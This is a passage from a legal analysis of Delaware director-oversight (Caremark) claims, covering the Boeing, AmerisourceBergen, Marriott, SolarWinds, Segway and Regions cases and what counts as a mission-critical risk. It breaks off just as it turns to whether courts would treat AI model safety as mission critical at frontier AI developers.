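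### A higher duty or an easier inference?

Lawyers disagree about whether these rulings changed what directors must do or only what judges will believe about them.

The language supports the view that the duty itself has risen. "Must be more rigorously exercised" describes conduct, and "more" would be redundant if directors owed the same effort on every subject. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* likewise describes a "heightened" responsibility that applies to both kinds of claim. Slights also wrote that Clovis's directors understood "(or should have understood)" that the company was misreporting its results. "Should have" is the language of negligence, and a court that meant it literally would be requiring less than bad faith for liability.

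*Boeing* supports this view better than anything Slights wrote. In *Stone*, Holland asked whether directors had utterly failed to implement any reporting system. Boeing's directors had a committee, a charter and annual compliance reports, so they certainly had some system. Zurn asked whether they had one for aircraft safety. A board could pass the first test and fail the second, so in this respect the content of the duty has changed.

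Those who see no change in the law point out that Slights still required plaintiffs to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Shortly after the "more rigorously exercised" sentence, he added that the law "does not demand omniscience". Seyfarth Shaw's *Another Caremark Duty to Monitor Suit Survives Motion to Dismiss in Delaware* (2019) concluded that he did not claim to transform the law. On this view, the importance of a risk is evidence of the directors' state of mind. Directors who spend hours of board time on one number, and sell shares based on it, probably read its label. Directors of an aircraft maker can hardly say that they never thought to ask about crashes. Once a judge accepts those inferences, both suits can survive a motion to dismiss under the old test.

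Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Further Developments in Delaware’s Duty of Director Oversight* (2019) is consistent with this second account. It suggests that, after *Clovis*, the pleading standard may protect directors less than people had thought when the compliance risk is mission critical. Bloomberg Law likewise credited *Marchand* with making it easier for oversight claims to survive a motion to dismiss, but an analysis it published after the Blue Bell trial called proof of directors' bad faith "seemingly insurmountable". Both observations make sense if the rulings made bad faith easier to infer at the pleading stage without changing the standard of fault.

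Zurn decided a second Boeing case in August 2026. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. By then Boeing had an Aerospace Safety Committee as a result of the 2022 settlement. The committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The stockholders argued that the board had ignored dozens of red flags. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the suit because the stockholders had not pleaded bad faith. She quoted Slights's remark about omniscience and applied it to "mission critical" operations, but left out his sentence about more rigorous oversight.

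Boeing workers had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and the Audit Committee learned from a 2023 report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn held that the report described a continuing risk that managers were working on, and that it did not call for board action. A demanding standard might have required the directors to step in. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, read the decision as confirming that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after events that make headlines.

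Supporters of the higher duty could reply that Boeing's directors won because they had met it. That is reasonable for information-systems claims, but the 2026 plaintiffs did not bring any. It is less convincing for red-flag claims, where Zurn gave managers' efforts the same presumption of good faith that directors get on any other subject. When she issued the second ruling, Zurn had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court, as Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm represented the defendants, point out. Her move gives the ruling some extra weight, because that court would hear any appeal in the Blue Bell case.

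The most plausible reading is that directors now need a system aimed at the critical risk itself, but still owe damages only if they knew they were not meeting that requirement. A Boeing director who sincerely thought the Audit Committee was overseeing aircraft safety would have been wrong about what the law required, but he would probably have won at trial if the judge believed him.

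## AmerisourceBergen: when one unit of a large company is mission critical

Blue Bell and Clovis each depended on one product, and commercial aircraft brought in more than half of Boeing's revenue. AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler that changed its name to Cencora in 2023, had many products and dozens of sites. Pension funds sued its directors twice, once over a small pharmacy that filled syringes with leftover cancer drugs and once over the company's sales of opioid painkillers. Seven people were defendants in both suits. Both claims survived the pleading stage, one only on appeal, but the company recovered $111 million from the opioid suit and nothing from the other.

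### The syringe pharmacy

AmerisourceBergen had two main divisions. One ran the ordinary wholesale business, with 27 distribution facilities. The other, the Specialty Group, was a looser collection of companies that included Oncology Supply, a distributor of cancer drugs in Dothan, Alabama. Oncology Supply's customers could order some drugs in pre-filled syringes, which came from a pharmacy called Medical Initiatives. The pharmacy did no other work, as Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock (2023) explains in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*.

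After a pharmacist draws a dose from a vial, a little of the drug is left over. This "overfill" is not meant for patients. According to the pension funds, the pharmacy collected it, pooled the contents of several vials and put the mixture into new syringes. If each vial held a tenth more than its label stated, ten vials would yield eleven doses, and the eleventh would cost the company nothing. Technicians who filled more syringes from the overfill earned higher bonuses.

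The funds also alleged that staff prepared the drugs in an unclean room and skipped the required sterility tests, which is dangerous for cancer patients. Neither the pharmacy nor Oncology Supply had registered with the FDA to repackage drugs. AmerisourceBergen closed the pharmacy in 2014.

In September 2017 the Specialty Group pleaded guilty to distributing misbranded drugs and agreed to pay $260 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerisourcebergen Specialty Group Pleads Guilty to Distributing Misbranded Drugs* (2017). Berman Tabacco, one of the funds' law firms, says the sum was a $208 million fine and a $52 million forfeiture. AmerisourceBergen then paid $625 million to settle civil claims, bringing the total to $885 million. One of those claims was that it had billed several doctors for the same vial and so overcharged federal health programmes.

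The offence, like the one Kruse admitted in 2023, was a misdemeanour that does not require an intent to deceive. The plea therefore showed that the group had broken the law, but not that any director knew about it. The funds had to rely on the warnings to show that.

### What the board heard about it

On 24 August 2020, Glasscock refused to dismiss the suit. Potter Anderson's summary of the ruling, *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, lists the warnings that the funds had pleaded. An independent report found weaknesses in the company's compliance in 2007, and a law firm's review found more in 2010. That year, the Specialty Group's former chief operating officer filed a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The Justice Department also served the Specialty Group with a subpoena.

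The 2007 report is the weakest of these as a red flag. Glasscock accepted the allegation that the board's Audit Committee never received it, and directors cannot consciously ignore a document they have not seen, though he also faulted the committee for ignoring the recommendations that followed from the report. The former officer's suit is much better evidence. The officer had helped run the division and alleged several specific compliance failures, and Glasscock inferred that the directors knew of these allegations. According to the complaint, they still did nothing about the syringe programme.

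The funds also brought an information-systems claim, alleging that the board had not devoted any part of a meeting to drug safety and compliance while the programme was running, and that the Audit Committee had received no reports on it. Glasscock thought the board probably had no effective reporting system, and held that the funds had adequately pleaded both kinds of oversight claim. But he spent most of his analysis on the red flags. Reynolds (2020), in *Chancery Explains How AmerisourceBergen Plaintiffs Caremark Claim Passed Pre-Suit Demand Test*, quotes him on the underlying principle that directors act in bad faith if they ignore a known duty to prevent breaches of positive law.

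### Why a small pharmacy mattered

Glasscock wrote that the board should have exercised its oversight rigorously because AmerisourceBergen worked in a highly regulated industry and the regulations protected health and safety. His wording resembles what Slights had written about Clovis the year before. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims* connects the ruling to a "mission-critical failure" to follow drug-safety rules. Miller (2020), in *Delaware Court Says Board Must Properly Monitor Mission Critical Compliance Risk*, also read the ruling as being about the "mission critical" operations of highly regulated companies.

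On this reasoning, compliance with drug-safety law across the company was mission critical, and the pharmacy was where the company had failed to comply. The pharmacy's size made little difference, because a distributor that ships unsafe drugs has failed at the same task whether the drugs come from its smallest unit or its main warehouse.

The directors of a large group could fairly object that they cannot follow every subsidiary. *Stone v. Ritter* gives them some protection, since AmSouth's trouble also started in a small part of the business and its directors avoided liability because the bank had a compliance programme. AmerisourceBergen had one too, but managers had left the pharmacy out of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *AmerisourceBergen Corp. To Pay $625 Million To Settle Civil Fraud Allegations* describes how the company excluded the entire syringe programme from its standard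 regulatory audits and its checks on each drug's pedigree, the record of who has owned it. If the auditors had visited the pharmacy and missed the pooling, the directors would have had a defence much like that of AmSouth's directors.

The pharmacy was also more useful to the group than its size suggests. According to the same release, the free doses let AmerisourceBergen offer discounts, which it used to win new customers and to keep those who bought its whole range of cancer drugs. Closing the pharmacy might therefore have reduced the group's ordinary sales.

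### A committee of one

After losing the motion to dismiss, AmerisourceBergen's board formed a special litigation committee, as Blue Bell's had done. It ended up with a single member, Dennis Nally. *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. CHOU (AmerisourceBergen)*, a page by BLB&G, another of the funds' law firms, dates his report to 22 September 2021. Nally concluded that most of AmerisourceBergen's board had not breached any duty and that the suit would harm the company, whereas Blue Bell's committee had backed the claims against Blue Bell's directors.

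His report, with 420 exhibits, described the board more fully than the complaint had. From 2002 to 2014 the Audit Committee met about ten times a year. At roughly half of those meetings, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel or another senior manager reported on compliance. The committee's chair read the reports from an anonymous hotline, and the chief compliance officer could speak to the committee directly.

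These facts count against the allegation that the board never spent time on compliance, but they do not fully answer it. They describe a general system, like the one Zurn found insufficient at Boeing in 2021, and a director could attend many meetings on compliance without learning about the syringes.

Under *Zapata*, Glasscock was reviewing Nally's work, so he did not have to settle that question himself. The funds argued that a committee of one is inherently suspect, and Glasscock agreed that its sole member must be "above reproach". He examined the work with what he called a "gimlet eye", found it adequate and dismissed the case on 17 November 2023. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc.* (Traynor, 2024). The 2020 ruling is still useful to plaintiffs as a reading of the law, but nobody proved the facts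 on which Glasscock based it.

### Suspicious orders for opioids

The other suit concerned the main wholesale division. AmerisourceBergen is one of three major wholesale distributors of opioid painkillers in the United States, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*. Federal law requires distributors to look for suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A small-town pharmacy that suddenly orders ten times its usual quantity of pills may be supplying addicts or dealers.

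The Lebanon County pension fund and the Teamsters fund began with a books-and-records demand, which the company resisted through a trial and an appeal. In January 2020 Laster ordered the company to produce the formal materials the board had received. Kramer Levin's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Stockholders Had a Proper Purpose* reports that he described the company's legal position as a "significant corporate trauma" and that analysts estimated resolving all the opioid litigation would cost $100 billion. Fox Rothschild (2020) notes that two congressional investigations had already concluded that the company failed to address suspicious orders.

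The funds used the board's minutes in their *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2022), drafted by Prickett, Jones & Elliott. They made these accusations, among others:

- The company flagged fewer than one order in a thousand as suspicious, according to BLB&G's *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*.
- It sought business from independent pharmacies, though it knew they were more likely to be "pill mills", which sell opioids to almost anyone, according to BLB&G's *AmerisourceBergen (Cencora)*.
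- The board approved a revised monitoring programme that was designed to flag fewer orders, according to Prickett, Jones & Elliott's *Appellants' Opening Brief*.

A low rate of flagged orders could also mean that nearly all the customers were honest. The accusation about the monitoring programme is more serious because it concerns the directors' own actions. If they knew the aim was to report less to the DEA, they did more than ignore a warning.

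The funds therefore added a *Massey claim*, which alleges that directors knowingly put profit ahead of obeying the law. The name comes from a 2011 Chancery case about the coal company Massey Energy. According to Hogan Lovells' *Lebanon County v. Collis*, the funds argued that the directors had pursued opioid sales without spending enough on controls to keep the drugs from being diverted to illegal use.

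### A federal judge's finding

While the suit was pending, a federal judge in West Virginia ruled for AmerisourceBergen and the other two big distributors. The city of Huntington and the surrounding county had sued them over the opioid crisis there. After a trial, the judge found that AmerisourceBergen had complied with its legal duties to control suspicious orders.

In *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis*, decided on 22 December 2022, Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case against the directors because a federal judge had found no violation by the company. He thought the funds' allegations were otherwise strong enough. But both of their theories assumed that the company had broken the law, and directors cannot knowingly tolerate violations that did not happen. The federal judge had heard the witnesses, so Laster felt unable to infer a violation from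 a complaint.

A week later the Justice Department sued AmerisourceBergen for failing to report suspicious orders from 2014 onwards. The government alleged that the company knew two pharmacies, in Florida and West Virginia, were selling drugs to likely addicts "in parking lots for cash", according to Medical Xpress' *US sues top drug firm over opioid distribution* (2022). The company denied wrongdoing. Cencora's *Executive perspective* accuses former DEA officials of trying to make private companies decide which pharmacies may dispense opioids. It also says the DEA received several suspicious order reports about one pharmacy in the government's complaint but let that pharmacy keep its registration. That is a reasonable criticism of the DEA, but it does not excuse a distributor from reporting other orders.

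The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's dismissal on 18 December 2023, a month after Glasscock had ended the syringe case. Justice Gary Traynor agreed with Laster that the funds had supported their accusations even without the West Virginia finding, according to *Delaware High Court Gives Investors Another Shot at Proving Pharma Directors Opioid* (Reynolds, 2023). Laster's mistake was how he used that finding. Under *judicial notice*, a court may accept a fact without evidence if nobody can reasonably dispute it. Laster could note that the West Virginia ruling existed, but Traynor held that he had "effectively" adopted another court's factual findings in a different case, according to Hogan Lovells.

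The reversal makes sense even if the West Virginia judge's reasoning is persuasive. The pension funds had not taken part in that trial and could not question its witnesses. The trial also concerned one city and county, while the funds were complaining about a national business. But because the reversal rested on a rule of evidence, Traynor did not need to decide how important opioids were to the company, and the decision adds less to the law of mission-critical risk than its fame might suggest.

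### The settlement

After the reversal, the company's special committee gave the funds more than 14 million pages of documents and testimony from other opioid cases, according to Kessler Topaz's *Cencora, Inc*. The parties disclosed a $111.25 million settlement on 15 August 2025. It would resolve claims that the directors had ignored years of red flags and failed to set up legally required monitoring systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cencora Directors Reach $111 Million Deal on Opioid Claims* (2025). The court approved the settlement after a hearing that November.

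Healthcare Dive calls the $111 million settlement a "slap on the wrist" compared with what the company had agreed to pay governments. It is less than 2 per cent of the $6.1 billion that AmerisourceBergen had promised the states by 2022. Healthcare Dive also describes the directors as paying, but BLB&G explain that the money came from insurers. Blue Bell's directors had little insurance, and Marchand's suit against them went to trial in 2026. A settlement's size may depend as much on the policy limits as on the strength of the evidence, so the amount is a poor guide to whether any of Cencora's directors acted in bad faith.

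### Did share of revenue matter?

No judge in the rulings so far set a minimum share of revenue for a mission-critical risk. The table compares the facts the judges relied on or could have relied on.

| Suit | Danger to people | Main regulator | Connection to the core business | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell (*Marchand*) | Contaminated food | FDA and state health departments | It was the company's product | Nearly all |
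| Clovis | An unproven cancer drug | FDA | It was the company's best hope of a product | None, as the company had no sales |
| Boeing, 2021 | Aircraft crashes | Federal Aviation Administration | It was the largest business | About 62 per cent |
| Syringes (*Chou*) | Unsterile cancer drugs | FDA | It helped to sell other cancer drugs | Small |
| Opioids (*Collis*) | Addiction and overdose | DEA | It was part of the main wholesale trade | One class of drugs among many |

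Clovis rules out revenue as the test, since a company with no sales can still have a mission-critical product. Penalties are a poor substitute, because nobody knows how large they will be until after the failure.

Danger and regulation are not enough to make a risk mission critical either. In February 2003, AmerisourceBergen's directors heard a presentation that named the DEA as the company's primary federal regulator. It also listed the FDA and the agencies for the environment, workplace safety and transport. A forklift can kill a warehouse worker, and federal rules govern forklifts too. If every regulated danger were mission critical, the phrase would cover most of what a large company does, not just the few subjects that a board must follow for itself. The category stays small because a risk must also be close to the core business. Drug safety meets that requirement, unlike forklift safety,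 because AmerisourceBergen is in business to supply drugs.

Revenue still matters indirectly, as evidence of what directors knew. Nobody on Blue Bell's board could overlook the safety of ice cream, but directors of a national wholesaler might honestly never have thought about an Alabama pharmacy. The smaller the unit, the more a plaintiff needs proof that somebody told the board about it. This helps explain why the funds' strongest arguments in both cases concerned warnings. It also makes *Chou* weaker authority for claiming that a board should have set up a system for a small unit it had heard nothing about.

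AmerisourceBergen is also an easier case than its size suggests. It had many subsidiaries but only one trade, and in its 2003 annual report it described itself as dedicated solely to the pharmaceutical supply channel. If a judge defines its core business as supplying drugs safely and legally, it looks rather like a monoline company. That depends on how broadly the judge describes the business, and neither suit provides a rule for doing so. A group that made medicines, insured cars and ran hotels would have no single purpose against which a judge could assess the risk, and a company like Alphabet, which sells advertising as well as AI, would present the same difficulty. The judge would have to decide what is critical to each business, and then whether the parent's directors must watch all of the businesses or only those large enough to threaten the group.

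## Marriott, SolarWinds and Segway: where calling a risk mission critical did not save the claim

Oversight claims multiplied after *Marchand*. Glasscock, who had let the AmerisourceBergen syringe suit proceed in 2020, complained in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) that they had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain". He said plaintiffs would find a corporate disaster and allege that the board had failed to prevent it. He dismissed the stockholders' suit over SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems, even though he agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company. A year earlier, Vice Chancellor Lori Will had dismissed a suit over a huge theft of guests' data from the hotel company Marriott.

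### Marriott and the Starwood database

Marriott bought Starwood, a rival hotel group, for $13 billion in September 2016. Two years later it discovered that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since 2014. They had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests, including passport numbers and payment card details. A St. Louis firefighters' pension fund obtained about 3,000 pages of company documents and then sued Marriott's directors and several officers.

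In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, Will (2021) called cybersecurity a "central compliance risk deserving of board level monitoring" at companies of all kinds. Her wording was close to Strine's in *Marchand*, though she did not label Marriott's cybersecurity "mission critical". Marriott's board had already ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk for 2016 and its second biggest for 2017. But Will added that the growing danger did not make an oversight claim any easier to plead.

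A claim that the board had no system for monitoring cybersecurity had little chance. Managers and outside auditors regularly briefed the board and its Audit Committee on the subject, and the company assessed the risk every year. Managers also passed on bad news, which, according to Marchand, Blue Bell's managers had not done.

The fund relied mainly on a red-flags claim. On 10 February 2017, less than five months after the purchase, Marriott's chief information officer told the board about weaknesses in Starwood's security. Starwood had not required its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standard, to encrypt card data throughout a transaction, or to use tokenisation, which replaces sensitive data with symbols that are useless to a thief. The full board did not return to the subject for a year.

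Will did not think these were warnings of illegality. A body founded by American Express, Mastercard, Visa and other card companies sets the standard, and businesses agree to it by contract, so a hotel that ignores it may breach a contract without breaking any law. The scientific standard in *Clovis* was different because it was part of a protocol agreed with the FDA. The fund argued that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, expected similar security from companies, but Will answered that nothing in the complaint showed that the directors knew of such a requirement or knew that Marriott was violating it.

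Managers had also given the directors a plan. At the February meeting, the chief information officer said that work on tokenisation would start immediately, and the board saw PwC's recommendations. A year later, managers reported that they were moving Starwood's systems to Marriott's standards and expected to finish in September 2019. Will conceded that, in hindsight, this was "probably too slow". She did not think it showed bad faith, because the complaint alleged nothing that would have given the full board reason to suspect managers of stalling.

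Britain's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million in October 2020 for violating European privacy rules. A federal judge in Maryland had also allowed customers to sue over the company's delay in telling them about the breach. Will distinguished these matters from the claim against the directors, who would be liable only if they had knowingly allowed a violation. The board learned about malicious software on Starwood's system on 18 September 2018, but investigators did not establish until 19 November that the hackers had accessed customers' personal information. Marriott announced the breach eleven days later.

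The fund also complained that the directors had bought Starwood without ordering any checks of its cybersecurity, even though cybersecurity was at the top of their own list of risks. Five days after the two companies signed their agreement, Starwood disclosed malicious software in the payment systems of 54 hotels. Will never considered this claim on its merits, because Delaware allows three years to bring it and the fund sued about ten weeks too late. The fund had taken nearly eleven months to file suit after demanding documents, and Will held that the demand did not pause the three-year period. Judges tell stockholders to request documents before suing, so under this ruling stockholders who follow that advice too slowly can lose their claims. The fund's claim might have failed anyway, since neglecting to inspect a purchase looks more like carelessness than disloyalty.

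### SolarWinds and 26 months without a report

SolarWinds was much more like Blue Bell. It earned all its revenue from software, and its main product, Orion, needed access to customers' computer networks to help manage them. The hackers hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which customers then installed. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds' shares lost almost 40 per cent of their value.

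SolarWinds went public in October 2018 and discovered the attack in December 2020. The stockholders based their claim on what the directors did about cybersecurity during those 26 months.

| Date | What happened | Which directors were involved |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Managers gave a briefing on cybersecurity | Four, at a meeting of the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee |
| April 2019 | The same committee added "cyber and data security" to the risks listed in its charter | Its members |
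| November 2019 | An outsider warned technical staff about an insecure company password, "solarwinds123" | None, so far as the complaint shows |
| January 2020, probably | The governance committee had listed cybersecurity as a possible topic, but no meeting on it took place | None |
| April 2020 | The Audit Committee discussed cybersecurity, according to minutes that the company produced late | Its members, if the minutes are accurate |
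| December 2020 | SolarWinds discovered the attack | The full board |

The Audit Committee was also responsible for cybersecurity. In 26 months, neither committee reported on it to the full board, and the board never discussed it.

Glasscock found no red flags that the directors had ignored. The stockholders pointed to the February briefing, but he called it an instance of oversight. Managers had described a general danger, and the complaint did not show that they had asked the board to act. The password was much more serious, and Glasscock thought it "farcical", but nobody had told the directors about it. A security specialist who resigned in 2017 had complained to executives, not the board, before the company went public.

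The information-systems claim was harder to dismiss. Glasscock accepted that a sham committee, such as one that never met, would not protect the board. But he saw no sign that SolarWinds' committees were shams, and one of them had received a briefing, discussed it and changed its own charter. The full board had therefore handed the subject to working committees. A prudent director might have worried when no report came back, he wrote, but failing to ask for one was a lapse of care, for which the company's charter protected directors from damages. He found that the committees and the board did have a reporting system, though a "subpar" one.

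He also made allowances for the directors, who were learning to run a public company and, for part of the period, dealing with the pandemic. The stockholders had not identified anything the committees knew and should have reported to the full board, or explained how such a report would have stopped the hackers.

Grant & Eisenhofer and other firms representing the stockholders attacked this reasoning in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2023). They asked whether *Marchand* would have been decided differently if Blue Bell's board had assigned food safety to two committees that then did nothing about it. They also pointed out that the February 2019 slides described cybersecurity as "mission critical to SolarWinds' business operations". Four directors had thus read the phrase "mission critical" before Strine used it about Blue Bell that June.

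The comparison counts against SolarWinds' directors, but it is not exact. Strine found no sign that Blue Bell's board had tried to monitor food safety, whereas at least one SolarWinds committee had spent part of a meeting on cybersecurity and accepted responsibility for it. *Boeing* is a closer comparison, because Zurn found there that a committee with a broad remit over risk was not enough. But SolarWinds' committee charters mentioned cybersecurity, while Boeing's did not mention aircraft safety. If that wording and one briefing made the difference, a board can protect itself with little effort.

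Glasscock also read *Marchand* narrowly. In his view, the lack of a system for a particular risk "does not itself demonstrate bad faith", and a plaintiff must show that bad faith was the reason the directors had none. Strine had inferred bad faith from the lack of any system for Blue Bell's most important risk. The two positions are compatible if the inference depends on how complete the neglect is, but Glasscock's wording gives directors more protection.

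The appeal did not clear this up, because the Delaware Supreme Court (2023) affirmed the dismissal on 17 May in a brief order that adopted Glasscock's reasons without adding any of its own.

### Why the missing law mattered

Both judges stressed that the plaintiffs had not shown a knowing violation of positive law. That requirement rests on the distinction Slights drew in *Clovis* between business risk and legal compliance.

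Suppose a software company expects that spending $20 million a year on security would prevent most attacks. Its directors may decide to spend $8 million and put the rest into new products. That may be foolish, but the business judgment rule protects them because making such trade-offs is their job. They cannot, however, save money by leaving out protections that a statute requires. A judge who finds that they knowingly did so does not have to assess whether the decision was sensible.

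A plaintiff who cannot point to a broken law has to use another part of the Disney definition of bad faith and show that directors intentionally failed to act despite a known duty. Glasscock assumed, without deciding, that directors have such a duty for cybersecurity. SolarWinds' stockholders had no broken law to cite, so they relied on 2018 guidance from the SEC and a New York Stock Exchange guide for directors. The SEC's guidance concerned what companies tell investors about cybersecurity, and Glasscock found nothing in it that required particular defences. The stockholders had not alleged that the stock exchange's guide was binding. Their lawyers replied on appeal that the SEC had been interpreting binding law. That is a fair point, but a company can comply with a disclosure rule by accurately describing poor defences.

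One of the two questions Glasscock left open was whether the duty of oversight covers business risk at all. Several Chancery judges had raised that question without answering it, and no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk. Glasscock thought he could imagine an extreme case in which directors acted in such bad faith that they would be liable, but he did not describe one.

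He also doubted whether a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to the board. He reasoned that the contamination at Blue Bell was, at least in theory, within the company's control. Will had made a similar point about Marriott, which she called "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator".

This distinction is weaker than it looks. Nobody at Blue Bell put listeria in the ice cream deliberately, and SolarWinds' own staff were responsible for its passwords. A better distinction is that selling contaminated ice cream breaks food law however the bacteria got in, whereas a company does not necessarily break any law when hackers tamper with its software. On that view, the doubt about outside criminals is largely the positive-law question again, and it would be much weaker if a statute required the company to keep them out.

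The case for covering business risk begins with *Marchand*, where Strine described what directors must monitor in broad terms that were not limited to legal compliance. Requiring a broken law would also have the odd result that directors of a company selling something dangerous in a field legislators had not yet reached would be safer from suit than directors of a heavily regulated company with a less dangerous product.

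The main objection to holding directors liable for failing to monitor business risk is hindsight. A 2009 ruling on Citigroup, which Glasscock quoted, warned that such liability would invite judges to decide afterwards whether directors had been prudent. Every failed investment carried a risk that somebody could have watched more closely. A statute at least gives judges a standard that existed before the disaster.

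Will expected the gap to narrow. She wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" as the laws on cybersecurity advance, which implies that a legislature can turn a business risk into a compliance risk. The same reasoning would apply to statutes that bind AI developers. Even under a new law, a plaintiff would still have to show that the directors knew of a violation or had made no good-faith effort to find out about one.

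### Segway's unpaid bills

Will considered business risk again in *Segway v. Cai*, decided on 14 December 2023. Segway, the scooter maker, had sued its former president, Judy Cai. Because the company itself was suing, it did not have to show demand futility. It relied on Laster's McDonald's ruling about officers earlier that year.

The dispute was about accounts receivable, the money customers owe for goods they have bought. According to Hogan Lovells' *Segway Inc. v. Cai*, Segway said its records were wrong and $5 million of receivables had not been properly booked. Segway accused Cai of ignoring customer problems that caused the receivables to rise. The D&O Diary's *Delaware Court High Barrier for Oversight Claims Against Officers* (2023) quotes the allegation that she "knew or should have known that there were potential issues" and did not tell the board.

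"Should have known" describes carelessness. Slights had used similar words about Clovis's directors, but he could infer from labelled slides that they did know. The plaintiff in Segway had no comparable evidence. Will dismissed the claim. Torys' *Caremark's exacting pleading standard applies equally to directors and officers* (2024) quotes her explanation that "generic financial matters are far from the sort of red flags" that could support such a claim. She said that a plaintiff must at least show that the officer made no good-faith effort to monitor "central compliance risks within her remit", a phrase Torys also quotes.

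A president is responsible for most of a company, so Cai's case depended on the meaning of "central compliance". Every company has unpaid bills and disorganized accounts, which may be serious without being illegal. If these counted as central compliance problems, a company could bring an oversight claim against its managers after any bad quarter.

The duty still covers some financial matters. In *Hughes v. Hu*, a 2020 case that Glasscock cited in *SolarWinds*, a Chancery judge inferred from "chronic deficiencies" in the audit committee's work that the board had failed to meaningfully oversee the company's financial statements. The law requires a public company to give investors accurate accounts, so a breakdown in accounting can be a compliance failure. Segway complained about problems with its customers and its books but did not connect them to a violation of law.

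The D&O Diary describes Will as somewhere between surprised and stunned that Segway had not sued Cai for breach of the duty of care. Since Cai was an officer, exculpation would not have protected her, and Segway could have tried to show gross negligence instead of bringing an oversight claim, which required bad faith. Sidley's *Bad Things Can Happen to Corporations* quotes Will as correcting the "misimpression" that oversight claims are easier to plead against officers than against directors.

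### Teligent and Regions

Two rulings from September 2025 show how the same limits apply in suits that partly succeeded. After the drug maker Teligent went bankrupt, the administrator of its bankruptcy plan sued its former directors and officers. The judge let the information-systems claim proceed. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed beyond motion* quotes the finding that the allegations were "about as close to an utter failure" to have a reasonable reporting system "as it gets".

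But the judge dismissed the red-flags claim, even though Teligent's board had heard about FDA warning letters and bad inspections. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the allegations suggested that nobody had fully explained to the directors how much the warnings mattered. In *Clovis*, by contrast, the board was well informed and only the red-flags claim survived. Showing that a board was uninformed makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the directors consciously ignored what they saw.

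In *Brewer v. Turner*, a stockholder sued directors of Regions, a bank that had paid $191 million to settle with the federal consumer finance regulator over allegedly illegal overdraft practices. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues report in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that the court found the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The allegations included a whistleblower's complaint that warned of illegality, while Marriott's stockholders had no such warning to cite. Illegal overdraft charges do not endanger customers' health as contaminated ice cream does, and a bank can survive without them. But a plaintiff who can show that directors knew of lawbreaking and let it continue has much less need to prove that the risk was mission critical.

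In the Regions case, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick dismissed the claims against directors who had left before the whistleblower's complaint or joined after the alleged misconduct ended, because they could not have consciously ignored something that happened outside their time on the board (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). She also dismissed claims against a group of officers because the plaintiff had not defended those claims in her written arguments. Regions therefore shows a limit on who can be liable, even though the rest of the red-flags claim went forward.

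### Sorting the dismissals

The judges often gave more than one reason for dismissing a claim. The table groups the claims by reason and lists what might have helped each plaintiff. It includes the second Boeing suit, which Zurn dismissed in August 2026.

| Reason | Claims | What might have helped the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| The board had a system | Marriott and SolarWinds | Evidence that the committees existed only on paper |
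| The plaintiff did not show a known breach of law | Marriott and SolarWinds | A warning to the directors that the company was breaking a particular law |
| The risk was not a central compliance risk | Segway | A legal duty that the accounting problems had breached |
| The plaintiff did not show bad faith | All three, Teligent's red-flags claim and the second Boeing suit | Evidence that the defendants understood a warning and chose to do nothing |

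Every dismissal discusses bad faith because the other reasons are largely tests for it. A director who sets up even a mediocre oversight system has probably not abandoned the job. One who has never heard that the company is breaking the law cannot have decided to let it continue. An officer who neglects a routine problem is more likely to be disorganised than disloyal.

The reasons are still separate obstacles. A statute requiring SolarWinds to secure its software would have answered Glasscock's point about positive law, but the stockholders would still have had to explain away the two committees and the February briefing. If the committees had never met, the stockholders would have had a much better information-systems claim, but Glasscock might then have had to decide whether the duty covers business risk.

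Proving that a risk is mission critical helps a plaintiff most when the board has done nothing about it. It helps much less once the board has held a briefing or approved a plan, because either is some evidence that the directors were trying, and the importance of the risk does not show that they acted in bad faith.

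## Would a court treat model safety as mission critical at a frontier AI developer?

A court would probably treat model safety as mission critical at OpenAI and Anthropic, and might do so at Alphabet. All three are frontier AI developers, companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models. This answer is an inference from cases about ice cream, drugs, aircraft and software, because no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026, when Law360 published *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The following month, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported that there was still no final decision. Stockholders sued at least four boards over AI in 2026, but mainly about copyright.

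### Four suits over training data

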